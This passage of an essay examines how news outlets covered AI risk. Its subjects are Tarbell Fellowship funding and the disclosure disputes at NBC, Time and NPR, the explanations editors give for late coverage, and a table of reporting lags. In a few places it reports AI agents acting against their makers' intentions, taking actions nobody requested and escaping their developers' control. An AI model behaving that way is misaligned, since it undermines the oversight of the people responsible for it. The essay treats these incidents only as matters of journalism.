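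Tarbell's recruiting also suggested a point of view. For the placements that began in 2025, its ideal applicants were people concerned about the potential risks of advanced AI. A year later, *Applications for the 2026 Tarbell Fellowship are open* instead sought people "thinking deeply about the implications of transformative artificial intelligence", though it still listed driving engagement with policy proposals among the reasons to become a journalist. The new wording makes room for sceptics, but the earlier wording supports critics who say the centre selected applicants who were worried about AI.

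Some of the donors have links to Anthropic. According to amuse on X, Tallinn led the company's first large funding round in 2021, Moskovitz also invested, and in 2025 Moskovitz and Tuna moved a stake worth an estimated $500 million into a nonprofit. They would no longer profit personally from that stake, though a rise in Anthropic's value could still give their philanthropy more to spend. It is hard to say which way these links would push a reporter, because a story that frightened the public about AI could help a company known for caution or bring in regulation that costs it money.

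The best testimony for Tarbell's fellows comes from Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception. In a review reproduced by Manifund, he wrote that they had often read the paper before interviewing him, asked critical questions and made far fewer factual errors than most reporters. Hobbhahn has an interest in the fellows because he is a source for some of them and was recommending a $10,000 donation to Tarbell, which pays them, at the time. His account is still consistent with what one would expect from three months of training.

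### Disclosure at NBC, Time and NPR

In 2025 a Tarbell fellow at NBC News wrote about accusations that OpenAI was using legal tactics to silence its opponents, including the Future of Life Institute. OpenAI complained privately to NBC. According to Semafor's *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, the company objected to who had paid for the reporting, not to the reporting. NBC then quietly added a note about the funding connection, which the Washington Examiner also mentions in its critical article *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*.

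This was a conflict of interest, because a donor to the reporter's programme appeared in the story as an alleged victim. The institute's contribution was small, and nobody seems to have shown that it influenced the story. But readers should not have had to learn of the conflict from a complaint by OpenAI, which had its own reasons to discredit the article.

In *Top media outlets fail to disclose who is bankrolling their AI reporters*, published by Fox News on 4 August 2026, Briceno (2026) reported that Time and The Verge were not disclosing that Tarbell, a nonprofit with an Anthropic investor among its backers, paid for AI reporters there. Tarbell's executive director, Cillian Crosson, replied that host outlets had to disclose fellowships on author pages, according to amuse on X. If both statements are accurate, either the outlets broke Tarbell's rule or Fox was looking for the disclosure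 in the articles. Readers who arrive from a search engine may never see a disclosure on an author page.

The dispute grew in September over Time's cover story, "The AI Tipping Point", which imagined AI improving itself beyond anyone's control. Harry Booth, Naomi Nix and Billy Perrigo wrote it for the issue of 12 October. On 15 September the commentator Jordan Schachtel posted on X that Tarbell funded two of the three and that Time had not disclosed this. Townhall, a conservative website, repeated the charge and named them as Booth and Perrigo.

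Tarbell says on its website that Time has hosted its fellows. The claims about the two reporters are much less certain. Townhall called them "affiliated" with Tarbell without saying when the connection began or ended, or whether it was a fellowship, a grant or something else. It printed no reply from Time. If Tarbell was paying a reporter's salary the month an article ran, the article itself should carry a note, but a line on the author page would be enough for a fellowship that had ended two years earlier.

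Tarbell probably did not give Perrigo his job or his interest in AI, since he was already at Time in February 2022 and his Kenyan investigations concerned present harms.

Schachtel went further, calling Tarbell an "AI doomer org" under Moskovitz's control that gave reporters large grants to insert such stories into prominent outlets. The grant records show that Moskovitz's organisation supplies most of the money, which gives it considerable potential influence but does not prove control. The published subjects of the grants also do not fit Schachtel's description very well, since they include jobs, military uses and China. The Washington Examiner's critical list of fellows' articles covered AI-assisted cheating, biased models, the energy use of data centres and models that mislead their users. Townhall itself conceded that the funding did not make the concerns unfounded.

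On 5 October Tarbell publicly announced a $480,000 grant to launch *Machine Gods*, the podcast that Roose and Newton make with NPR, and $250,000 for NPR's Power and Influence team, according to amuse on X. Editor and Publisher's *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* describes a pledge, evidently Tarbell's, to spend that sum on AI coverage by the end of 2027.

| Outlet | Tarbell's support | Possible conflict | Disclosure |
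|---|---|---|---|
| NBC News, 2025 | A fellow's pay | The story featured a Tarbell donor | A note, added after OpenAI complained |
| Time, September 2026 | Unclear for the cover's writers | The story was about dangers that worry Tarbell's donors | None, according to critics |
| *Machine Gods*, from October 2026 | $480,000 | Newton also judges Tarbell's reporting grants | Thanks in the credits |

Committed listeners can learn of the grant from the credits, but people who see only the hosts' social media posts cannot. Newton's position is the most awkward, because he helps decide which other journalists receive Tarbell's money while his own show depends partly on it. Roose had argued in the Times for years before the grant that people should take AI's dangers seriously, so it may have rewarded his views but could hardly have created them.

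Readers also can't learn from a note on an article that an expert quoted in it works for an organisation that shares donors with the reporter's funder. In November amuse on X raised this problem about coverage of the fall of Nvidia's chief executive, in which two fellows had quoted the same expert, whose foundation shares two of Tarbell's donors.

### Money from other directions

Other donors have different priorities. The Pulitzer Center's AI Accountability Fellowship gives journalists up to $25,000 each. The Center's *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows* introduced nine reporters who would spend ten months on subjects such as surveillance, government decisions and the construction of AI infrastructure. In the announcement, the Center accused Big Tech of "capturing media through grantmaking and pushing inevitability and extinction narratives". The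 Center therefore also has a view on AI, and applicants might reasonably guess that a proposal about extinction would do badly. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism has had reporters from both programmes.

AI companies also fund journalism. OpenAI supports a fellowship programme at the Lenfest Institute, a nonprofit that helps newsrooms, according to a notice on the institute's *A front-row view of generative AI at news organizations*. The programme is about using AI, not reporting on it, so the conflict of interest is less direct, but it could still make a newsroom reluctant to criticise the company that paid for its tools and training.

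### Does the money change the coverage?

Chuan, Cools, Vicsek and their colleagues counted AI coverage without sorting outlets by who paid them, and much of the coverage they studied appeared before the licensing deals and Tarbell's expansion. Their counts cannot show whether the deals or donor funding change what newspapers print.

A few episodes suggest that a publisher's deal or lawsuit with an AI company doesn't simply dictate its coverage. Two years into its deal with OpenAI, Time published a headline saying that the company had lost control of a model. The Times, which is suing OpenAI, had a motive to make the company look bad, but its strongest chatbot investigation relied largely on what OpenAI's own staff told it. These are prominent stories, though, and any influence would probably be easier to find in small decisions, such as which launches to cover or whom to call for a second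 opinion.

The dates of the deals would allow a better test. A researcher could compare the Post's coverage of OpenAI before and after April 2025 with its coverage of Google over the same months, then do the same at outlets that had no deal. If the Post became gentler with OpenAI but not with Google, the deal would be a likely explanation, provided that nothing else had changed OpenAI's reputation. Much else did change, including the first wrongful-death suit, so the comparison would need the outlets without deals.

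Tarbell's influence would be harder to isolate. Comparing fellows with colleagues covering the same events at the same outlet could show whether fellows write more about loss of control or quote different experts. It couldn't show whether the money caused the difference, because people already worried about AI may be more likely to apply. The writer behind amuse on X argues that Tarbell exerts its influence by choosing whom to fund. He says it rejected his grant application and those of all the neutral or favourable journalists he knew who had applied. He doesn't say how many there were, and Tarbell may also have rejected many journalists who were worried about AI. Tarbell's records of what each applicant proposed and which proposals won could be used to test his claim.

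## Why coverage is thin or late: the reasons editors give, tested against the cases

When journalists explain gaps in AI coverage, they mostly cite speed, difficulty and lack of time, and seldom mention donors or licensing deals. Few senior editors have explained their own decisions in public. The most candid is Brett Neely, who supervises the NPR team that received Tarbell's $250,000. In NPR's *For reporters covering AI, keeping up with story is both tough* (October 2026), a colleague asked him which story he wished he had covered more, and he named the Hugging Face break-in. "I don't think we understood the gravity of it immediately in the moment," he said. His team needed a few days to respond in a way he felt good about, partly because the facts came out "in dribs and drabs".

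Time's leaders have been more confident. In a staff memo that TIME (2026) published on 31 August, editor in chief Sam Jacobs and executive editor Alex Altman called AI "the most consequential story of our time" and announced new hires, but did not discuss anything the magazine had missed. The publisher of The New York Times has talked mainly about copyright, while its reporters have talked mainly about the risks themselves. Editors at The Washington Post seem to have published nothing comparable. Most of the usual explanations for thin or late coverage therefore come from reporters, professors and critics who did not make the editorial decisions.

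### Forecasts that nobody can check

Michael Vermeer, who studies the security risks of new technologies at the research organisation RAND, says predictions of extinction are best understood as "prophecies". He thinks they all depend on assumptions that nobody can test, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won’t extinguish humanity on their own* (2026). Charlie Warzel, a staff writer at The Atlantic, told Straight Arrow's *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what’s happening* that a "healthy press" should concentrate on what is possible now. Neely also wants his reporters to cover harm happening today, and not only "whether or not we're building Skynet", the murderous computer network in the Terminator films.

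RAND's own work shows that parts of a forecast can be examined. In 2025 Vermeer and his colleagues studied three ways that AI might cause extinction: nuclear weapons, pathogens and deliberate changes to the climate. They found that all three would require human action and that anyone attempting one would face serious obstacles, but they could not rule out extinction.

The physicist Davila Montenegro (2026), in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, offers editors a way to break such a warning into parts. A researcher who says that AI could kill everyone by 2030 must show that AI will have dangerous abilities by then, that people will deploy it, that it will defeat the safeguards, and that the result will be extinction rather than a smaller disaster. A reporter can ask for evidence at each step. After Coxon's warning, laboratory tests offered some evidence about abilities,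 and the August reports on Hugging Face offered some about safeguards. Neither showed how an attack on a company would lead to everyone's death.

Forecasts are hard to check, which helps explain why reporting on the 2023 extinction statement was thin, since the statement contained nothing to test. That difficulty does not explain why newspapers were slow to notice the Bing chatbot's behaviour, which a user had described on a public forum, or the deaths that followed long conversations with chatbots. It has not always stopped editors from publishing, either. The New Yorker ran Paul Brodeur's articles on power lines seven years before the National Research Council finished reviewing the evidence.

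### Waiting for an event

Marisa Porto, a journalism professor at the University of North Carolina, told Straight Arrow that in the news industry, "the system rewards what's new to the marketplace." If she is right, a warning that experts have repeated for years will get little coverage until a specific event gives editors something new to report.

Employees had quit AI companies and issued warnings before September 2026. William Saunders told a Senate committee in 2024 that he had resigned from OpenAI because he had lost faith in its ability to make responsible decisions. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic, writing that "the world is in peril". Understanding AI's *How a single tweet transformed the AI safety debate* notes that neither departure drew as much attention as Coxon's. By 9 September, Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with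 our lives*, had already reported Evan Hubinger's reply that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet.

In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (2026), Lambert compares the earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground. He thinks the Hugging Face break-in and OpenAI's announcement of a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, a famous mathematical problem, had dried the ground by September. That is plausible, but it is easy to find such explanations after the event. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* adds a more practical reason. Coxon had sought advice from friends and people in the AI safety community, who quickly spread his message with help from researchers at nonprofit organisations.

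The table compares the delays in the earlier cases and what prompted each story. The third column shows whether an outsider could have found the first trace.

| Case | First trace | Public? | First major story | Lag | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiation sickness, denied | Hiroshima, 6 August 1945 | Partly | The New York Times, 12 September 1945 | 37 days | Army press tour |
| Radiation sickness, described | Hiroshima, 6 August 1945 | Partly | The New Yorker, 31 August 1946 | 390 days | Hersey's reporting in Japan |
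| Shuttle booster seals | NASA briefing, August 1985 | No | The New York Times, by 9 February 1986 | 5 to 6 months | The Challenger accident |
| Power lines | Savitz's study, 1987 | Yes | The New Yorker, 12 June 1989 | About 1.5 to 2.5 years | Brodeur's reporting |
| Kenyan data labellers | Work ends, March 2022 | No | Time, 18 January 2023 | About 10 months | Leaked documents and ChatGPT's success |
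| Bing's chatbot | Forum complaint, 23 November 2022 | Yes | The New York Times, 16 February 2023 | 85 days | Microsoft's invitation to testers |
| Deaths linked to chatbots | La Libre's story, 28 March 2023 | Yes | The New York Times, 23 October 2024 | 575 days | Garcia's lawsuit |
| OpenAI's exit agreements | Provision adopted, 2019 | No | Vox, 17 May 2024 | 4.4 to 5.4 years | Resignations of safety staff |
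| GPT-4o's safety tests | Model launched, 13 May 2024 | No | The Washington Post, 12 July 2024 | 60 days | Anonymous insiders |
| Delusional users | Reddit thread, 29 April 2025 | Yes | The New York Times, 13 June 2025 | 45 days | Users' accounts |
| Hugging Face break-in | Company's notice, 16 July 2026 | Yes | Fortune and The New York Times, 21 July 2026 | 5 days | OpenAI's statement |
| Coxon's warning | His post, 7 September 2026 | Yes | Several outlets, by 9 September 2026 | 2 days at most | The post itself |

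In four cases the first trace was secret, so a reporter without a source could not have found it. In six cases the first trace was public, and the story came anywhere from two days to two and a half years later. One of the two quickest stories followed a famous company's admission, and the other followed a post that millions of people saw.

Most of the stories appeared after an army, a company, a plaintiff, a departing employee or someone else outside the newsroom had acted. Hersey, Brodeur and Perrigo are the clearest exceptions. There is therefore good evidence that the need for an event helps explain the timing, but it can't explain why Coxon's resignation became a national story and Sharma's did not. The lags in the table probably understate the problem, because the table leaves out any danger that no major outlet reported.

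### A difficult subject that changes quickly

Porto considers speed the biggest problem in AI reporting. Emily Bell, who directs Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, thinks AI is harder to cover than the early internet or the first smartphones. She says in *'Journalists are feeding the AI hype machine'* that reporters now have to deal with product announcements, executives' posts and experts' instant criticism all at once.

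Felix Simon, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, has a theory of how such coverage develops, which he calls a hype cycle. He set it out in Columbia Journalism Review's *How the media is covering ChatGPT*, published in 2023:

1. A new technology raises expectations and promises.
2. Coverage splits between predictions of catastrophe and predictions of utopia.
3. After a few months reporters turn to the technology's real effects, and the excitement cools.

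Coverage of ChatGPT fits the beginning of Simon's cycle. Online coverage took off in January and February 2023, about two months after the launch. By then BuzzFeed had said it would use ChatGPT to produce content, and Microsoft and Google had announced their own chatbots. The end of the cycle fits less well. Vicsek and colleagues found cautious reporting on everyday uses of AI in the year before ChatGPT, so nuanced coverage came before the extreme coverage. Nearly four years after the launch, newspapers were again running many stories about catastrophe. The cycle may describe coverage of one product better than coverage of a technology whose makers keep releasing new versions.

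As a reason for thin or late coverage, the difficulty of the subject is easier to document than the speed at which it changes. *Eighteen pitfalls to beware of in AI journalism* draws on more than 50 articles from major publications and concludes that most journalists are not familiar enough with the technology. It lists recurring faults, including repeating companies' publicity, using too many pictures of robots and describing AI tools as if they acted by themselves. The last fault has become harder to judge since 2026, when some AI agents took actions that nobody had requested.

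The Hugging Face break-in partly supports Neely's explanation, because the scale of the attack became clear only in August. But the company's first notice was in plain language, and the large outlets still took five days to cover it. Other cases required no technical knowledge. Reporters needed to understand payslips to cover the Kenyan workers' pay, and contracts to cover OpenAI's exit agreements.

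Speed seems to harm follow-up more than first reports. Porto complains that reporters rarely return to ask whether a product worked or whom it affected, because by then "we've often moved on to the next new thing". But reporters can follow up quickly. Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September to let outside evaluators examine their models before release, and within about a month NPR aired a story by Huo Jingnan, who had interviewed evaluators. They said that they did not get enough time and that their results were poor at predicting how a model would behave.

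### Money

Paris Martineau, a technology reporter at The Information, blamed the quality of ChatGPT coverage on lost advertising revenue, smaller newsrooms and the need to attract readers from search engines. "It is systemic," she told Columbia Journalism Review. Porto also says news organisations struggle to pay for deeper reporting in the current economy.

A shortage of money should lead to many shallow stories rather than few stories, since a reporter can rewrite a company's announcement in an hour and the result may bring in readers. This fits the experience of the British tabloid reporters with traffic targets, but a shortage of money does not fit the finances of The New York Times. In the second quarter of 2026 the newspaper had 13.35 million paid subscribers, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *'Original reporting' critical to democracy's defense, says New York Times publisher* (2026).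 Its digital-only subscription revenue was $407.9 million, up 16.4 percent from a year earlier. Sulzberger is right that AI companies threaten publishers' income, but the Times can still afford investigations.

Time was also expanding before Coxon's post. Its memo announced senior correspondents in Washington and London, a permanent move to San Francisco for Harry Booth, and an AI newsletter five days a week. Naomi Nix, the Washington correspondent, had spent four years covering Meta and other social media companies for The Washington Post. Time gained a specialist whom a competitor had lost, so its expansion did not simply add to the number of experienced reporters on the subject.

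Nor did the richest newsroom always publish first, since Vox beat the Times to OpenAI's exit agreements.

### Advertising the companies' power

Some critics think editors should be wary of frightening stories because such stories make AI companies look powerful. The Daily Beast's *Generative AI Isn’t Our Gateway to Heaven Nor a Frankenstein Monster* uses the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's claim to have built something astonishing and merely adds that it will ruin people's lives.

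No editor at the Times, the Post or Time seems to have given this as a reason for holding back a story. The advice came from critics, and the coverage suggests that editors did not follow it. The Los Angeles Times columnist wrote at the end of September that almost every news website and cable show had taken up the subject of doom.

Whether the warnings work as advertising is also uncertain. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, argues that companies seeking such publicity would not discourage their current employees from discussing extinction. He has long urged people to take the danger seriously, but OpenAI's old exit agreements give his claim some support. Anthropic warned of "existential risks to humanity" in a leaked prospectus for its sale of shares, but this is poor evidence of a marketing campaign, because investors may sue a company that leaves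 a risk out of its prospectus.

Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* describes left-leaning critics responding to Coxon almost automatically that the companies were "just trying to scare us". The writer thought this might be partly true but suited the critics' assumptions too well. He also had little respect for the probabilities of extinction that current and former employees were giving. Marcus, a frequent critic of AI companies, believed Coxon was exaggerating how soon the danger might arrive but called his account of the laboratories plausible.

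### Disagreement among experts

An editor might also hesitate because specialists disagree. The Korea Times editorial *AI's risks are no reason for panic* (2026) calls forecasts of extinction "far from an expert consensus", citing the International AI Safety Report, Stanford University's AI Index and a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Howard Kurtz had raised the same difficulty.

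Reporters usually deal with disagreement by quoting both sides. In *Balance as bias*, Boykoff and Boykoff (2004) argue that this habit misled readers of climate coverage. They searched the Times, the Post, the Los Angeles Times and The Wall Street Journal for "global warming" and found 3,543 news stories from 1988 to 2002. They excluded opinion pieces and letters, then coded a random sample of 636 articles.

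By that time the United Nations' panel of climate scientists had concluded, with growing confidence, that human activity was helping to warm the planet. Of the 340 sampled articles that discussed the cause, 53 percent gave roughly equal attention to this view and to the idea that the warming was entirely natural. Another 35 percent reported both views but stressed the human contribution, which was closest to what the scientists thought. About 6 percent stressed doubts about the human contribution, and about 6 percent presented it without an opposing view. Boykoff and Boykoff called this a bias, meaning distorted information, not support for a political party. By trying to be fair, reporters had given a small group of sceptics far more weight than they had in the science.

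In 1988 and 1989 most of the newspapers' articles stressed the human contribution to climate change. Balanced accounts became the norm in 1990, as sceptics organised and government officials replaced scientists as reporters' most-quoted sources. Bennett's theory of indexing would predict that change. Industry groups also worked to make the science appear disputed. Under a plan leaked in 1998, oil companies and their allies would spend $600,000 on influencing the media and measure their success partly by the share of news articles that questioned climate science.

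Boykoff and Boykoff found even more balance in articles about what governments should do. Of 367 such articles, 78 percent gave roughly equal attention to cautious, voluntary measures and to urgent, compulsory ones. This is weaker evidence of false balance. The blog Inkstain (2008) accepted that newspapers had a problem with false balance but objected that the study confused what the science says with what people ought to do. Scientists can establish that the planet is warming, but a newspaper has good reason to report several opinions on how much a country should spend to stop it.

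No scientific body comparable to the United Nations' climate panel has concluded that AI is likely to cause human extinction, and even Turing Award winners disagree about the danger. Oil companies promoted doubt about global warming, whereas the heads of several AI companies have helped spread alarm about AI. A reporter who quotes a sceptic about extinction is therefore describing the field accurately. The Times's mistake in 2023 was to leave its sceptics unnamed and their reasons mostly unexplained.

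Boykoff and Boykoff's warning applies better to the narrower question of whether AI agents have acted against their makers' intentions. OpenAI and two outside groups documented this in August 2026. The Korea Times did not deny the incidents but blamed them on lapses in oversight and engineering. A story that gave equal space to someone who thought the agents had never left their test environment would repeat the mistake of the climate coverage.

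The lack of consensus that extinction is likely doesn't mean there is a consensus that it is unlikely. The editorial cites "numerous technical analyses" that found such threats all but implausible but names none of them, and RAND's paper was more cautious than that. Disagreement also usually attracts reporters, as it did in September. Editors have good reason to let disagreement affect how they write a story, but it is a poor reason not to publish one.

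### Readers' interest

Neely said that NPR's audience and news programmes wanted much more AI coverage after Coxon's post, which suggests that they had wanted less before. The pollster David Shor, whose figures Mowshowitz quotes, found that the importance voters gave to AI rose as much in about a week as in the whole previous year. AI still ranked only 22nd of 39 issues, about level with crime, but 64 percent of voters thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival.

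These figures do not show that public indifference kept the subject out of the newspapers, because thin coverage may have caused the indifference. People learn about distant dangers largely from the news. Shor's poll followed days of television interviews with Coxon, so it cannot show whether public concern or press coverage came first. Lambert thinks that "fear sells". If he is right, editors who wanted readers had reason to print more about extinction in the quiet years.

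Hannah Yang, the Times executive responsible for subscriptions, told a conference in Seoul that she deliberately does not know which articles persuade people to subscribe. "I don't want that information to influence what our newsroom decides to cover," she said, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Guardian, New York Times sound alarm as AI pulls readers away* (2026). Her statement does not cover what editors learn from other figures, such as how many people open an article. Sulzberger attributes part of the paper's success to telling stories that others do not tell, so by his own standard a lack of popular interest would be a weak excuse for thin coverage.

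### Old false alarms

People who think the coverage is excessive often cite earlier scares, such as the Y2K bug or, in Blaze Media's *The New York Times is grasping at straws* (2026), Iraq's supposed weapons. Editors do not seem to have cited false alarms as a reason for printing less about AI. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru, whom Nielsen quotes, has nearly the opposite complaint, that the same news organisations promote AI whenever it is fashionable without checking what they wrote decades ago.

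The older cases are mixed, and three well-known episodes can't show how often alarms turn out to be true. An editor can learn more from how the evidence changed afterwards. Further study did not strengthen the evidence that power lines are harmful, but it has so far strengthened the evidence that AI agents can escape their makers' control. Neither comparison helps much in judging the risk of extinction, for which there is no equivalent record.

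### Is the coverage thin?

The number of articles about AI is no longer small. Six months after ChatGPT's release, it was receiving about as much news coverage as cryptocurrencies had in 2021, when Bitcoin's price peaked, according to Columbia Journalism Review. Jenna Burrell, of the research institute Data & Society, suggested that one reason was that ChatGPT affected journalists' own work. The complaint that there were too few articles was more justified before ChatGPT, when the Times printed little more than one article a week mainly about AI.

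The depth of the coverage varies more. Simon says journalists often accept developers' claims without serious scrutiny, and Subramaniam Vincent, who directs a journalism ethics programme at Santa Clara University, says companies' predictions tend to lead the coverage. The Times's investigation of ChatGPT's flattery and its analysis of Grok's images were much more thorough. The reporters had conversations, pictures or dozens of willing employees to work from. Reporters covering the safety of unreleased models have rarely had comparable sources.

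The answer also depends on the danger. Before ChatGPT, the newspapers printed little about runaway AI but a good deal about software that worked badly or unfairly. In September 2026 the critics complained of the reverse. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argued that framing AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption leads people to overlook data centres and AI weapons. Bode agreed that rushed uses of AI could kill many people but said the news was not about those uses. According to its memo, however, Time had covered data centres in Norway, Tennessee and Texas. Without a count of the autumn's articles, we cannot tell whether such reporting shrank or merely attracted less notice than Coxon.

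The press was most clearly late in a few cases where the danger was public and it did not follow up, especially the Belgian death and the five days after Hugging Face's notice. In other cases, the large papers were late mainly because someone was hiding the facts or because a smaller outlet had a better source.

### Causes that editors seldom mention

Editors may sincerely believe the explanations they give in interviews and still be wrong. The best-documented cause of delay in these cases is that the people who knew most withheld information from reporters, as happened with the bomb, the shuttle's seals and OpenAI's exit agreements. Neely came closest to this explanation when he described facts arriving slowly, although he did not blame OpenAI.

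Reporters' reliance on companies is also well documented, and Time's memo shows why a newsroom might accept this. Its editors promised "access and accountability" and praised a cover story based on "unprecedented access" inside OpenAI. The story came out on 26 August, the day that OpenAI and the outside researchers published their reports on the break-in. Time also plans a forum in Washington to bring together influential AI leaders. Editors can print a tough article about a company that gives them interviews and sends speakers to their events, as Time has done, but they have more to lose than a reporter who gets neither.

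Custom may explain some omissions that money and difficulty can't. The Nation blamed the silence over Sulzberger's speech on a reluctance to write about competitors. The same reluctance might make editors slower to follow another paper's scoop, though the cases offer no firm evidence either way.

Some of the failures were probably ordinary errors of judgement. Neely's admission that his team did not see how serious the break-in was is more believable than a general complaint about budgets, because he was describing his own decision and had nothing to gain by admitting the mistake. Records of the story ideas that editors rejected, and the reasons they gave at the time, would be better evidence, but newsrooms do not normally publish them. A researcher who obtained these records from the Times, the Post and Time could check, for example, how many reporters proposed a story about chatbots and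 vulnerable users between the Belgian death in 2023 and Garcia's lawsuit in 2024.
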